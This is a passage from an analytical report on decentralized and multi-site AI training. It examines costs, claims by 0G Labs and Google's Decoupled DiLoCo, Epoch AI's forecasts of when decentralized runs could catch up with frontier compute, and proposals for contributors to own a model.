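| Rented cluster | $6.8 million | $2.0 billion |
| Scattered rented servers | $22 million | $12 billion |
| Home graphics cards | $21 million | $11 billion |

The actual penalty could be smaller or larger, as the DiLoCo experiments showed. At 0.32, electricity for the home cards would cost $1.9 billion, almost as much as renting a whole cluster. The break-even payment would fall from 15 cents per card-hour to less than 9 cents, leaving the owner about half a cent after electricity.

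The table also leaves out how much prices would rise if a network tried to rent about 820,000 H100s, or 5 million RTX 4090s, for 200 days. SMM's September report describes a customer in China who offered 100,000 yuan per server per month for three months, 18 percent above the usual range for H100s, and found nobody who could supply them.

Prices can also jump without any such buyer. *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that the price of renting a B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in the spring, around the time of new frontier model releases. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that by September, H200 rents had risen 160 percent since January and H100 rents 35 percent. When rents rise, owners of idle chips would also charge more to take part.

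At late-2026 prices, buying new RTX 5090 gaming cards for a network costs about as much as buying H100s with the same computing power. TechRadar's *Have Lenovo and HP run out of RTX 5090 desktops?* found 5090s listed at $4,500 to $7,680, with many out of stock. That is $21,000 to $37,000 per H100-equivalent, before adding the rest of the computer, while an H100 costs $25,000 to $35,000, according to Spheron. Gensyn argues that consumer devices often deliver more performance per dollar than data-center cards, and this was true of the 5090 at its launch price of $1,999, or about $9,500 per H100-equivalent.

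### 0G Labs' 95 percent and its record

In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) claims that its approach achieves an "approximately 95% cost reduction". The company credits the number to Forbes and gives no calculation or baseline.

At the efficiencies assumed here, training on scattered H100s would be 95 percent cheaper than on a rented cluster only if they rented for less than 5 cents an hour, which would not cover their electricity. If the owners of idle H100s charged only for electricity, the saving would be about 91 percent. It would reach 95 percent only when compared with something like CoreWeave's list price. Home cards would save at most about 46 percent, even if their owners earned nothing.

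0G Labs also says that it trained the largest decentralized model on record, with 107 billion parameters, over "ordinary 1 Gbps internet connections". The evidence is *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at China Mobile and 0G. They used 160 of Nvidia's A800 chips in 20 servers and used software to limit the links between them to 1 gigabit per second. 0G concedes in an article that the bandwidth was simulated and calls the run a proof of concept. The press release dates the training to July 2025, although the paper reporting the results appeared in June.

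DiLoCoX combines a pipeline with infrequent, compressed exchanges, which take place while training continues. It processed 3,728 tokens per second, 357 times as many as ordinary data parallelism over the same slow links. This is a real improvement over a method that nobody would use on such links, but it doesn't show a saving over a data center:

6 × 107 billion × 3,728 ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

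The 160 chips have a combined peak speed of 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so utilization was below 5 percent. At 40 percent utilization, the same chips would process about 31,000 tokens per second. DiLoCoX therefore used about eight times as much chip time per token as a good cluster would, not counting any loss in learning efficiency.

After 4,000 steps, the model's loss was also higher, at 4.20 compared with 3.90 for ordinary data parallelism. The difference is almost 8 percent, though Qi and colleagues call it negligible. It corresponds to nearly five times the compute under the conversion from the DiLoCo experiments, but that conversion is unreliable for a model so early in its training. Without compression, the loss was 4.02, but the network processed less than a third as many tokens per second.

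Qi and colleagues don't give the batch size, so the exact number of training tokens is unknown. At a typical batch of half a million tokens, 4,000 steps would come to 2 billion tokens. At the reported speed, even 100 days of training would have covered only 32 billion. The text came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million words, so the model would have trained on the same articles many times.

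Training on even 32 billion tokens would take only 2 × 10²² FLOP, a third of INTELLECT-1's training compute and less than a twentieth of Covenant-72B's. The test shows that the software can handle a model with 107 billion parameters, but it did not produce a usable language model. In March 2026, 0G Labs announced that it had begun training the model again and would publish the finished version. At the speed reported in the paper, training on as much text as Covenant-72B would take more than nine years.

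## Ten gigawatts over many sites: distributed training with one owner

Training on scattered hardware is expensive partly because the links between machines are slow, but a company that spreads a run over its own data centers can buy faster links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) describes a 23-site design for a run 100 times as large as Grok 4's, with a network that adds less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers. Google and a startup called Core Automation have since trained much smaller models across distant sites. These cases suggest that distance alone won't stop a company with enough chips.

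### The ten-gigawatt design

A developer would spread training over many sites to get enough electricity. Ten gigawatts is more than the largest US power plant can generate, and few places could supply that much to a single customer. But many gas plants run only when demand peaks. The Rock Springs plant in Maryland generates 2 percent of the electricity it could over a year, which leaves almost 800 megawatts unused on average. Epoch AI's design places a data center near each of 23 such plants in the eastern United States and connects the sites in a ring with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Epoch AI doubts that so much of these plants' capacity would be available, and uses them only to estimate how much power a region could supply.

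The sites would hold about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At 30 percent utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, the chips could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach that size in 2028 or 2029. Even the smallest site, at 300 megawatts, would have 110,000 chips, or about 275,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as New Carlisle had at the end of 2025.

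The design uses ordinary data parallelism between the sites, with an exchange at every step, so it loses no learning efficiency. Epoch AI imagines a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, and 2,000 trillion tokens of text. Extrapolating from research by Bergsma and colleagues, it puts the critical batch size at 1.1 billion tokens:

2,000 trillion ÷ 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million steps

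100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds per step

To keep the delay below 5 percent, each exchange has to finish in about a quarter of a second. Each site sends half of its data in either direction around the ring, so a link carries roughly one gradient each way. At 6 petabits per second (Pbps, or a million gigabits per second):

72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 Pbps ≈ 0.19 seconds

Travel through 4,800 kilometers of fiber adds 0.024 seconds, bringing the total for each exchange to about 0.22 seconds. At worst, the exchanges would add five days to a 100-day run. A 6 Pbps link has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, and equals the combined upload speed of 100 million homes at 60 Mbps each. Over a 10 Gbps business connection, one exchange would take 32 hours.

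The result depends heavily on the batch size, which is 17 times the largest that DeepSeek-V3 used. With DeepSeek's batch of 63 million tokens, each step would last only 0.27 seconds. The signal's travel time would then take up 9 percent of a step, and more bandwidth could not reduce it. Overlapping the exchange with computing would help, but the design has much less room for error than the 5 percent figure suggests.

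### Why the fiber is worth buying

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for switches. That is about 0.5 percent of the roughly $90 billion it would cost to build the data centers, and less than 0.2 percent of the total once the $150 billion for racks of chips is included.

This cost estimate is probably too low, because the breakdown lists no transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. At 800 gigabits per second per channel, a 6 Pbps link has 7,500 channels, and each channel needs a transceiver at both ends. The 23 links would need about 345,000 transceivers. At an assumed price of $5,000 each, they would add $1.7 billion and bring the network's cost to $2.1 billion, which is still less than 1 percent of the project's total.

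A company could avoid most of this expense by using a DiLoCo-style method to exchange updates every 24 steps. If the transfer ran continuously in the background, a link of about 10 terabits per second (Tbps) would be enough, 1/600 of the bandwidth in Epoch AI's design. But if the model learned even 1 percent less efficiently, the company would waste $2.4 billion worth of data centers and chips, more than the network costs. Epoch AI's extrapolation from the DiLoCo experiments implies that efficiency would fall by almost half with 23 replicas. The penalty may be far smaller for such a large model, but fiber looks like the safer choice for a company that can afford the chips.

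Large companies seem to be buying it. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, says Microsoft has signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. That is many times Epoch AI's estimate, though the deals may cover much more than one training network.

### Why large sites come first

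Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can get enough power there. Every long-distance link can fail, and each extra site makes a training run harder to schedule and save. The company also has to go through several permitting systems and get permission to lay fiber across state lines. With a single campus, it has a wider choice of training methods, because methods that tolerate slow links also work inside one building, while a future method that needs constant communication might work only there.

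Limits on electricity supply favor spreading training over many sites. Utilities hesitate to build multi-gigawatt connections for a customer that may go bankrupt or need less power than it expected. Requests for more than 200 megawatts already take over 55 months to process, and even the strongest US transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to turn to networks mainly for clusters above 10 gigawatts, and to build them from sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Its article is inconsistent about how large single sites will get before then, giving "multi-gigawatt" in the summary and up to one gigawatt in the text. Colossus 2 has since passed one gigawatt.

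Meanwhile, companies are linking sites that are closer together. Google's Virgo network connects a whole campus as a single system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. SemiAnalysis describes how Google could connect its regional clusters in Ohio and in Iowa and Nebraska to train one model on several gigawatts. In July 2026 the networking company DriveNets (2026) announced a link between two clusters of Nvidia H200 chips 52 miles apart. It carries 111.2 Tbps, about a fiftieth of what one link in Epoch AI's design would need. DriveNets, which sells the equipment, calls this the first commercial deployment of its kind.

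### Google's Decoupled DiLoCo

Google has a different reason for loosening the connection between groups of chips, which is that a single broken chip can stop an ordinary training run. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster with 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. Earlier versions of DiLoCo reduced the traffic between replicas but still made every replica wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that removes this wait.

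Each replica is a large group of chips that trains at its own pace. As in Streaming DiLoCo, the replicas exchange the model piece by piece while they train, here one of 24 parts at each step. A central program called the syncer combines their versions of that part and sends back an updated one. The syncer can go ahead as soon as one replica has sent its version, but it uses any spare time to wait for others. If a replica fails, the rest keep training. When it recovers, it can copy the current state from another replica.

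The syncer also gives some replicas more influence than others:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

Both numbers are counted from the last exchange. A replica that has lost half its chips processes half as many tokens in the same number of steps, so it has a quarter of the usual weight.

Douillard and colleagues simulated how much of a cluster's time would go into useful training if each chip failed once a year:

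| | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stops after a failure | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Ordinary training, continues with fewer chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 replicas | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), the blog post that announced the method, compares 88 percent with 27 percent. The fairer comparison is with 58 percent, because large developers can already continue training with fewer chips after a failure. The gain is still about half, and it would be just as useful in a single building. But these figures come from simulated clusters roughly a thousand times larger than the ones Google used for its experiments.

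The model's quality hardly suffered. Google trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using eight replicas and no simulated failures. The model averaged 69.8 percent on text benchmarks and 58.8 on vision benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. With failures simulated for 1.2 million chips, the scores were 69.8 and 58.6. Models with up to 9 billion parameters and two mixture-of-experts models gave similar results. However, benchmark scores are an imprecise measure of learning efficiency. On MMMU, a test of reasoning about images, scores for ordinary training ranged from 32.4 to 36.2 depending on the simulated failure rate. Variation this large could easily hide the 1.25-fold compute penalty that the results of Charles and colleagues imply for eight replicas.

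Mixing chip types also caused little trouble. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, four replicas ran on one type of Google TPU and four on another, and the slowest replicas were 18 percent slower than the fastest. Google then added random differences in speed. When the syncer waited for every replica, the chips did useful work only 84 percent of the time. When it never waited, the chips were always busy, but the average vision score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting only in spare moments kept the chips busy and raised the score to 37.0.

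To test training over real distances, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions connected by links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization, and says that existing internet connections between data centers could provide that bandwidth without new fiber. He doesn't say how many tokens the model was trained on. The 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, a sixteenth of Covenant-72B's training compute, so Google's published experiments are also far from frontier scale.

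### Core Automation's two clusters

Core Automation, a much smaller company, has trained a model over the longest distance, by its own account. In November 2026 it said it had trained a model with about 32 billion parameters on two clusters some 9,000 miles apart, connected by a 25 Gbps link. The Decoder reported that Jerry Tworek started the company after leaving OpenAI in January 2026, and that it wants to automate its own research.

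They are at least physically plausible. A signal needs about 0.07 seconds to travel 9,000 miles through fiber, so latency would be a minor problem for two replicas. Bandwidth is a tighter limit:

32 billion × 16 bits ÷ 25 Gbps ≈ 20 seconds

If the clusters had exchanged full gradients at every step, they would have spent much of their time waiting, unless the steps were unusually long. With an exchange every 30 steps, the delay would average 0.7 seconds per step, and overlapping communication with computation could hide it. Learning efficiency is also easiest to maintain with two replicas, which showed no measurable penalty in the larger DiLoCo experiments. The run is evidence that clusters on opposite sides of the world can train together, but it didn't test training across hundreds of clusters.

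### Distributed location and distributed ownership

A company that moves a training run from one campus to 23 still pays for all the hardware and can stop the run. Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the publication Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centers that could supply a frontier run, even if the run uses several locations. Spreading a run over more sites makes it easier for those companies to find power, but distributed ownership would require other people to supply the chips.

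Some of the methods would still help pooled clusters. Covenant-72B's servers seem to have had connections in the same range as Google's 2 to 5 Gbps links. Covenant AI's fixed training window may have left fast servers idle, and a syncer that doesn't wait for everyone could keep them working. But Google's method assumes that every replica is honest. The weight it gives each replica's update depends on the token count that the replica reports, so a cheater in a permissionless network could claim more tokens to gain more influence. With a minimum of one replica per exchange, a single participant could sometimes change the model alone. An open network would need checks like Covenant AI's and someone trustworthy to run the syncer.

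Home machines would benefit less, because several machines would first have to form a pipeline to hold one replica. Epoch AI's design would not help them, because it relies on fiber that no household or small cloud company could buy.

The largest companies may gain the most from this research. Google also tested what happens when extra chips become available for part of a run, as they might at night when fewer customers use them. Going from 4 replicas to 16 during those periods cut the training time of a 2-billion-parameter model by 38 percent, compared with 20 percent for ordinary training, with no clear loss of quality. A company with millions of chips has plenty of idle hardware, including older chips that it could now combine with new ones. Linking sites also eases the power shortage that might otherwise slow such companies. Epoch AI concludes that electricity is unlikely to hold back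 AI scaling by much. If so, a network of small owners would have to catch up with a frontier that keeps advancing as fast as before.

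## Epoch AI's projection of when decentralized runs could catch up

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of decentralized runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends held, decentralized runs would close a thousandfold gap in five and a half years. Epoch AI did not expect this, because it doubted networks could recruit enough hardware. Growth stalled in 2026, earlier than its reasoning implied. The largest decentralized run completed that year had already started when the forecast appeared, and the runs that began afterwards seem to have been far smaller.

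### The catch-up formula

If one quantity grows 20-fold a year and the other 5-fold, the gap between them shrinks to a quarter each year. The time until it disappears is

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(decentralized growth ÷ frontier growth)

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5) = 6.91 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 5.0

This estimate of five years is half a year shorter than Epoch AI's. Five and a half years would fit a roughly 2,000-fold gap in compute, which is Grok 4's lead over a run of 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A run of that size is near the middle of Epoch AI's range for the largest decentralized runs, 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so Epoch AI may have compared trend lines rather than individual records. The difference matters a little for its conclusion that decentralized runs won't catch up "this decade", because five years end in December 2030 and five and a half in mid-2031.

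| Gap | Decentralized growth per year | Frontier growth per year | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20× | 5× | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 20× | 5× | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 20× | 4× | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 20× | 6× | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 14× | 5× | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 10× | 5× | 10 |
| 1,000 | 6× | 5× | 38 |
| 1,000 | 5× | 5× | never |

The projected catch-up date depends mostly on how fast decentralized runs grow. The size of the current gap matters less, since a gap ten times as large would add only 1.7 years. Epoch AI extrapolates that a network of 10,000 replicas would need six times the compute to match a centralized model, which would add another 1.3 years. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for the frontier's growth rate is 4 to 6 times per year, and that range moves the date by less than a year in either direction.

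### Where the 20-fold growth comes from

Epoch AI derives this rate from a 600,000-fold increase in the compute of decentralized runs since 2020. At 20-fold a year, that increase would take 4.4 years. Over five full years, it averages 14-fold a year.

If the latest run in that comparison used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the first used about 10¹⁸, which is some 40 minutes of work for a single H100. Almost any later project looks like explosive growth next to a starting point that small. The volunteers who trained the Bengali model sahajBERT in 2021 make a better one, because they produced a model that people could use. Their machines ran for eight days at roughly the speed of two H100s:

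2 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 691,200 seconds ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The true figure could be a fifth of that, because home machines rarely reach 40 percent utilization. From that earlier run to Covenant-72B, training compute grew between 900-fold and 4,400-fold in a little under five years, or about four to six times a year. Between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B in early 2026, it grew eightfold in about 14 months, or about six times a year. These rates are close to the frontier's, so if they continued, decentralized runs would take decades to catch up or never would.

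*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) credits the same researchers with a run that took volunteers 22 days and would have taken a server with eight V100s more than three months. This doesn't match the researchers' own account of sahajBERT, so the run may have trained another model. If the figures are right, growth since 2021 has been only about threefold a year.

Two endpoints give only a crude measure of a trend. Epoch AI may have fitted a line through many runs instead, but the tiny experiments of 2020 would affect that line too. The growth rates have nevertheless become the best-known part of the analysis. Import AI (2026), an issue of Clark's newsletter, presented the contrast between 20-fold and 5-fold growth as the most important takeaway, followed by the thousandfold gap.

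### How much hardware a network could recruit

In principle, enough chips exist for decentralized training to reach frontier scale. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 among Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The largest sites, such as New Carlisle, had about 300,000 each, less than 2 percent of the total. Epoch AI thinks a significant share of the world's chips could be idle for long periods but doesn't estimate the share. It considers most of the total stock unavailable to a decentralized network.

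The stock has grown quickly since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an overview of its recent findings, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate the total would be about 41 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. In the third quarter alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100s, more than all the chips at Colossus 2. This growth gives a decentralized network more hardware to draw on, but the largest site has grown even faster and now holds a larger share. Colossus 2 would have about 3.6 percent of the total.

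Epoch AI used Folding@home's peak speed and the value of Bitcoin's mining equipment to estimate how much of the stock a network could attract. It concluded that today's networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as large. Runs could also last longer, so they could use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute.

| | Folding@home's peak | Investment on Bitcoin's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Training run in 100 days | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
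| Room for larger networks | 30× | 3,000× |
| Room for larger runs | 50× | 5,000× |
| Time to use it up at 20× a year | 1.3 years | 2.8 years |
| Frontier's remaining lead by then | about 160× | about 20× |

The last two rows are this report's own calculations, based on Epoch AI's growth rates and a 1,000-fold gap. The table's figures for both precedents are generous. The volunteers of 2020 could have supplied only about a tenth of the compute shown, although the same number of people with today's graphics cards could come close to it. The Bitcoin figure assumes that people would spend as much on AI chips as miners have spent on their machines.

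Even so, the more generous limit is far too low. If the frontier kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP after five years. A decentralized run of that size would need over 3 million times as much compute as today's largest decentralized run, while investment on Bitcoin's scale would allow only 5,000 times as much. To finish in 100 days at 40 percent utilization, the run would need about 450 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly a quarter of the world's stock at the end of 2030, even if the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, and the frontier company would need another quarter for its own run.

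Bandwidth could also limit decentralized runs, though Epoch AI doubts that it will anytime soon. It estimates that INTELLECT-1's network could have trained a model eight times as large with stronger compression, and sixteen times as large if it had also overlapped communication with computing. Because training compute grows with the square of model size, the larger model would have taken 256 times INTELLECT-1's compute, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still only 3 percent of Grok 4's. The limit could be higher, because Covenant-72B used much stronger compression than this estimate assumes.

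### Why the growth would last one to three years, not three to six

Epoch AI says that room for runs 50 to 5,000 times as large would let the current growth continue for 3 to 6 years. This is a mistake. At 20-fold a year:

ln(50) ÷ ln(20) ≈ 1.3 years

ln(5,000) ÷ ln(20) ≈ 2.8 years

Dividing by ln(4) instead gives 2.8 and 6.1 years, which round to 3 and 6. Epoch AI may therefore have used the rate at which decentralized runs gain on the frontier rather than the rate at which they grow. Using that rate would be correct only if the limits rose fivefold a year. They should rise somewhat, because people buy newer chips. If they rose 2.6-fold a year, in line with the world's computing capacity, the growth could last 1.9 to 4.2 years.

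The error makes the article look more favorable to decentralized training than its figures justify. If 20-fold growth could last six years, decentralized runs would have time to reach the frontier, which would take five and a half years, and the conclusion that networks will run out of hardware first would not follow. With the correct figures, decentralized runs would remain about 20-fold behind even with investment on Bitcoin's scale.

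Epoch AI's speed for the Templar network is about 13 times what Covenant-72B's token counts imply. It also conflicts with the article's statement that Folding@home's peak was 30 times that of the current network, because the reported peak was only 2.7 times Epoch AI's speed for Templar. A factor of 30 implies a current network with about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which is close to the speed implied by the token counts.

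The catch-up estimate is unaffected because it compares the compute of whole runs. But at Epoch AI's growth rates, anyone who started from the speeds in the article would get 4.1 years, instead of six years with the corrected speed.

### The runs of 2026

With 20-fold annual growth, the largest decentralized run would reach about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, or 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the trend line passed through the middle of Epoch AI's range. No run close to either size seems to have appeared by early December.

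The most serious claim to a new record comes from Macrocosmos, which runs IOTA, another Bittensor subnet. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes an "early pretraining run" of a model with 100 billion parameters, split into 16 pipeline stages on single graphics processors. It ran at about 65 percent of the speed of an equivalent data center. Cruz considers it the largest pretraining run yet conducted over the open internet. By parameter count it may be, but TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that it used 48 of Nvidia's A100 chips in five US data centers. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and Cruz gives a utilization of about 30 percent:

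48 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

In 100 days, this network could perform 4 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of Covenant-72B's training compute. Matching Covenant-72B would take it almost three and a half years. TAO Daily also calls Orion-100B cheaper because the chips for one copy of the model cost about $20 per hour, compared with $50 for a Covenant-72B server. But that server has over three times the peak speed, so Orion-100B is no cheaper per FLOP at peak speed.

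TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model* reports on a small run that began on 3 June with 3 billion parameters and a target of 50 billion tokens. Completing it would take 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, not much more than the upper estimate for sahajBERT five years earlier.

| Run | When | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | September 2025 to early 2026 | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Orion-100B | by June 2026 | 4 × 10²² for every 100 days |
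| Pluralis-8B | May to June 2026 | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| Chutes' 8-billion-parameter model | presented September 2026 | about 5 × 10²¹ |
| The 3-billion-parameter run | from June 2026 | 9 × 10²⁰ (target) |

The table leaves out the models from the Teutonic contest, whose participants train alone, and runs by Google and Core Automation, which control all the machines they use. It also leaves out the new training run for the 107-billion-parameter model that 0G Labs announced in March 2026. At the speed of the company's original test, that run would have performed about 5 × 10²² FLOP by early December.

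The record barely moved in the year after the forecast, and the runs that started in 2026 were smaller than those of 2025. They also used smaller networks. Pluralis-8B's network had a combined peak speed equal to about 40 H100s, and Orion-100B's equaled about 15, while the servers that submitted updates for Covenant-72B equaled about 440.

One year is too short to establish a long-term rate, because records come in jumps and a single well-funded run could produce the next one. But returning to the 20-fold trend by the end of 2027 would take a decentralized run of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half of Grok 4's training compute and 500 times Covenant-72B's.

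In the meantime, a small team with its own supply of chips started a larger run. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that the organization Open Athena began training in August with a team of ten full-time employees. With 23 billion active parameters and a planned 18 trillion tokens, the run would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. Anyone can follow the code, data and progress, but the run doesn't depend on strangers for hardware. Training can evidently be this open without being decentralized, provided that somebody gives the team access to enough chips.

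### How fast the frontier is moving

The growth rate of frontier training compute is hard to update because the leading companies no longer disclose how much they use. If the largest runs of late 2026 used between 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, frontier compute has grown between 1.7-fold and 5.4-fold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025. That range is too wide to confirm or refute fivefold annual growth.

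Indirect evidence suggests that growth in frontier training compute has not slowed much. The largest known site went from about 300,000 H100-equivalents to 1.475 million in eleven months. Epoch AI reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Those figures include the cost of running finished models, but each dollar also buys more computing than it did a year earlier. Fivefold annual growth remains a reasonable estimate, though threefold or fourfold is also possible.

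Growth in frontier training compute could slow later. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the computing power used for frontier runs grows only about 2.4-fold a year. Longer runs account for part of the remaining growth in training compute, and Epoch AI considers runs of more than a year unlikely. A company can also give a larger share of its chips to one run, but it can't increase that share indefinitely.

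If growth in frontier training compute slowed to 2.4-fold a year and growth in decentralized runs returned to 20-fold, decentralized runs would close a thousandfold gap in 3.3 years. Both would be at about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times what Epoch AI thinks investment on Bitcoin's scale could support.

The gap itself has widened, because the frontier moved on while the decentralized record stood still. Covenant-72B is now between 2,000 and 10,000 times smaller than the estimated frontier. At fivefold growth, the frontier takes 4.7 to 5.7 years to advance that far. Starting in December 2026, these scenarios lead to very different dates:

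| Decentralized growth per year | Frontier growth per year | Years to catch up from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20× | 5× | 5.5 to 6.7 |
| 6× | 5× | 42 to 51 |
| 6× | 2.4× | 8 to 10 |

The last row is probably the most favorable case that doesn't require a return to 20-fold growth. Networks would still have to find several times more hardware every year for most of a decade, while competing with the frontier companies for the same chips.

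### Other forecasts

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts only the frontier's growth, but it states its assumptions in more detail. Its median scenario assumes that the frontier keeps growing 4.6-fold a year until 2030, when the hardware for the largest run would cost $200 billion. Investment levels off at $30 billion in a conservative scenario and reaches $1 trillion in an aggressive one. These investment paths roughly match the average of estimates that thirteen staff members gave in March 2025.

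In Epoch AI's median scenario, around 30 notable models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute by the start of 2027, and over 200 do by the start of 2030. If the compute used in decentralized runs grew 20-fold a year from the end of 2025, a decentralized run would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in autumn 2027. If it grew sixfold a year from Covenant-72B, that would happen in early 2029, when more than a hundred centralized models would probably have passed the threshold already. If investment leveled off, the frontier would advance more slowly, which would help decentralized networks catch up, but investors might also be less willing to fund those networks.

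People who favor decentralized training have made bolder forecasts. BlockEden.xyz expected a trillion-parameter run in May 2026, but the run seems never to have produced a model. If it had used as much text as Covenant-72B, it would have taken 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and kept growth near Epoch AI's trend.

Fair Observer's July 2026 opinion article *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* claims that decentralized networks are closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. As evidence, it cites Pluralis-8B and the 72-billion-parameter run from earlier in the year, whose parameter count it treats as a record. It also says that Pluralis used thousands of graphics processors, whereas Avraham and colleagues report 330 contributor nodes. The measure that matters for catching up is training compute, and Pluralis-8B used one-eighteenth as much as the earlier run.

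## The case that pooled hardware could loosen the concentration of AI, and the replies

Decentralized runs fell behind Epoch AI's growth trend in 2026, but the argument for pooling hardware doesn't depend on one year's record. Most of the world's AI chips are outside any single data center, and Pluralis Research and Gensyn argue that the chips' owners would lend them to a network in return for a share of the model. The shares are a weak point because they would be worth something only if nobody could copy the model, and most of them would go to whoever already has the most hardware. Meanwhile, a nonprofit team of about ten people with donated chips has used more computing power to train an openly developed model than any decentralized network has.

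### The optimists' argument

In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long argues that decentralized training could compete on price but considers price secondary. Customers move to whichever model is best, so its developer can spread the cost of even a very expensive training run over many users. Success therefore depends on who can assemble the most computing power. Meta, one of the richest companies, planned to buy 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, which would draw 0.24 gigawatts. Bitcoin's miners drew an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022. If payment can attract 70 times as much hardware, measured by power, as Meta planned to buy, a decentralized network might train the best models.

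Gensyn adds that ever larger runs will be too expensive for almost everyone. It expected frontier runs to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which would take about 20 million H100-equivalents, and it cites Anthropic's prediction that models would soon cost $100 billion. One or two companies might then control all the leading systems, and outside researchers could not test their ideas at full scale. Gensyn wants to pool laptops, gaming computers and eventually phones, and to pay their owners in a coin that can gain value as the network grows, with larger rewards for those who join early.

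This plan needs only a network large enough to produce a model that people will pay for, so it doesn't depend on generous volunteers or cheap training. Long suggests starting small, with fine-tuned versions of existing open models, such as image generators for particular fields. The network could attract more hardware as its models became more useful.

The comparison with Bitcoin has weakened since Long made it. By the latest estimates, Bitcoin draws only about 17 times as much power as the single site Colossus 2. AI hardware is also far more expensive per megawatt, so replacing all of Bitcoin's machines would cost less than building Colossus 2. Gensyn's point about money also applies to networks. If $100 billion is too much for one company, a network's members would still have to raise the same sum, more than three times what it would cost to replace Bitcoin's hardware.

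Long also expects home machines to save the cost of cooling, which he puts at about 40 percent of a data center's operating expenses. But hardware is so expensive that electricity makes up only about 6 percent of what a hyperscaler pays per chip-hour, so cheaper cooling would not offset the low utilization of scattered machines.

### How contributors could own a model

Long (2024) argues in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that volunteers alone can't supply enough hardware, so contributors should own the model in proportion to the computing they supply. They would receive credentials that grant access to the model, which they could sell to customers. Long sees this as an alternative to companies that sell access to closed models and to companies that release their weights. He expects free releases to end, because developers will eventually have to earn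 back the hundreds of millions of dollars they spend.

The scheme works only if nobody can take the model out of the network. Long accepts that an ordinary data center could run the finished model more cheaply than scattered machines could. If somebody had a copy, customers would use that copy instead, and the credentials would lose their value.

Pipelines offer some protection against theft because each participant holds only a few layers, but a thief could leave and rejoin under new names until he had collected every stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* describes a defense in which neighboring stages keep changing the form of the numbers they exchange. Suppose the first stage sends the number 6 and the second multiplies it by 5 to get 30. The stages then agree on a secret factor of 2, so the first sends 12 and the second multiplies it by 2.5, which still gives 30. A thief who combines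 the old first stage with the new second stage gets 15 instead of 30. In a real model, the secret is a large random matrix, which both stages discard after use.

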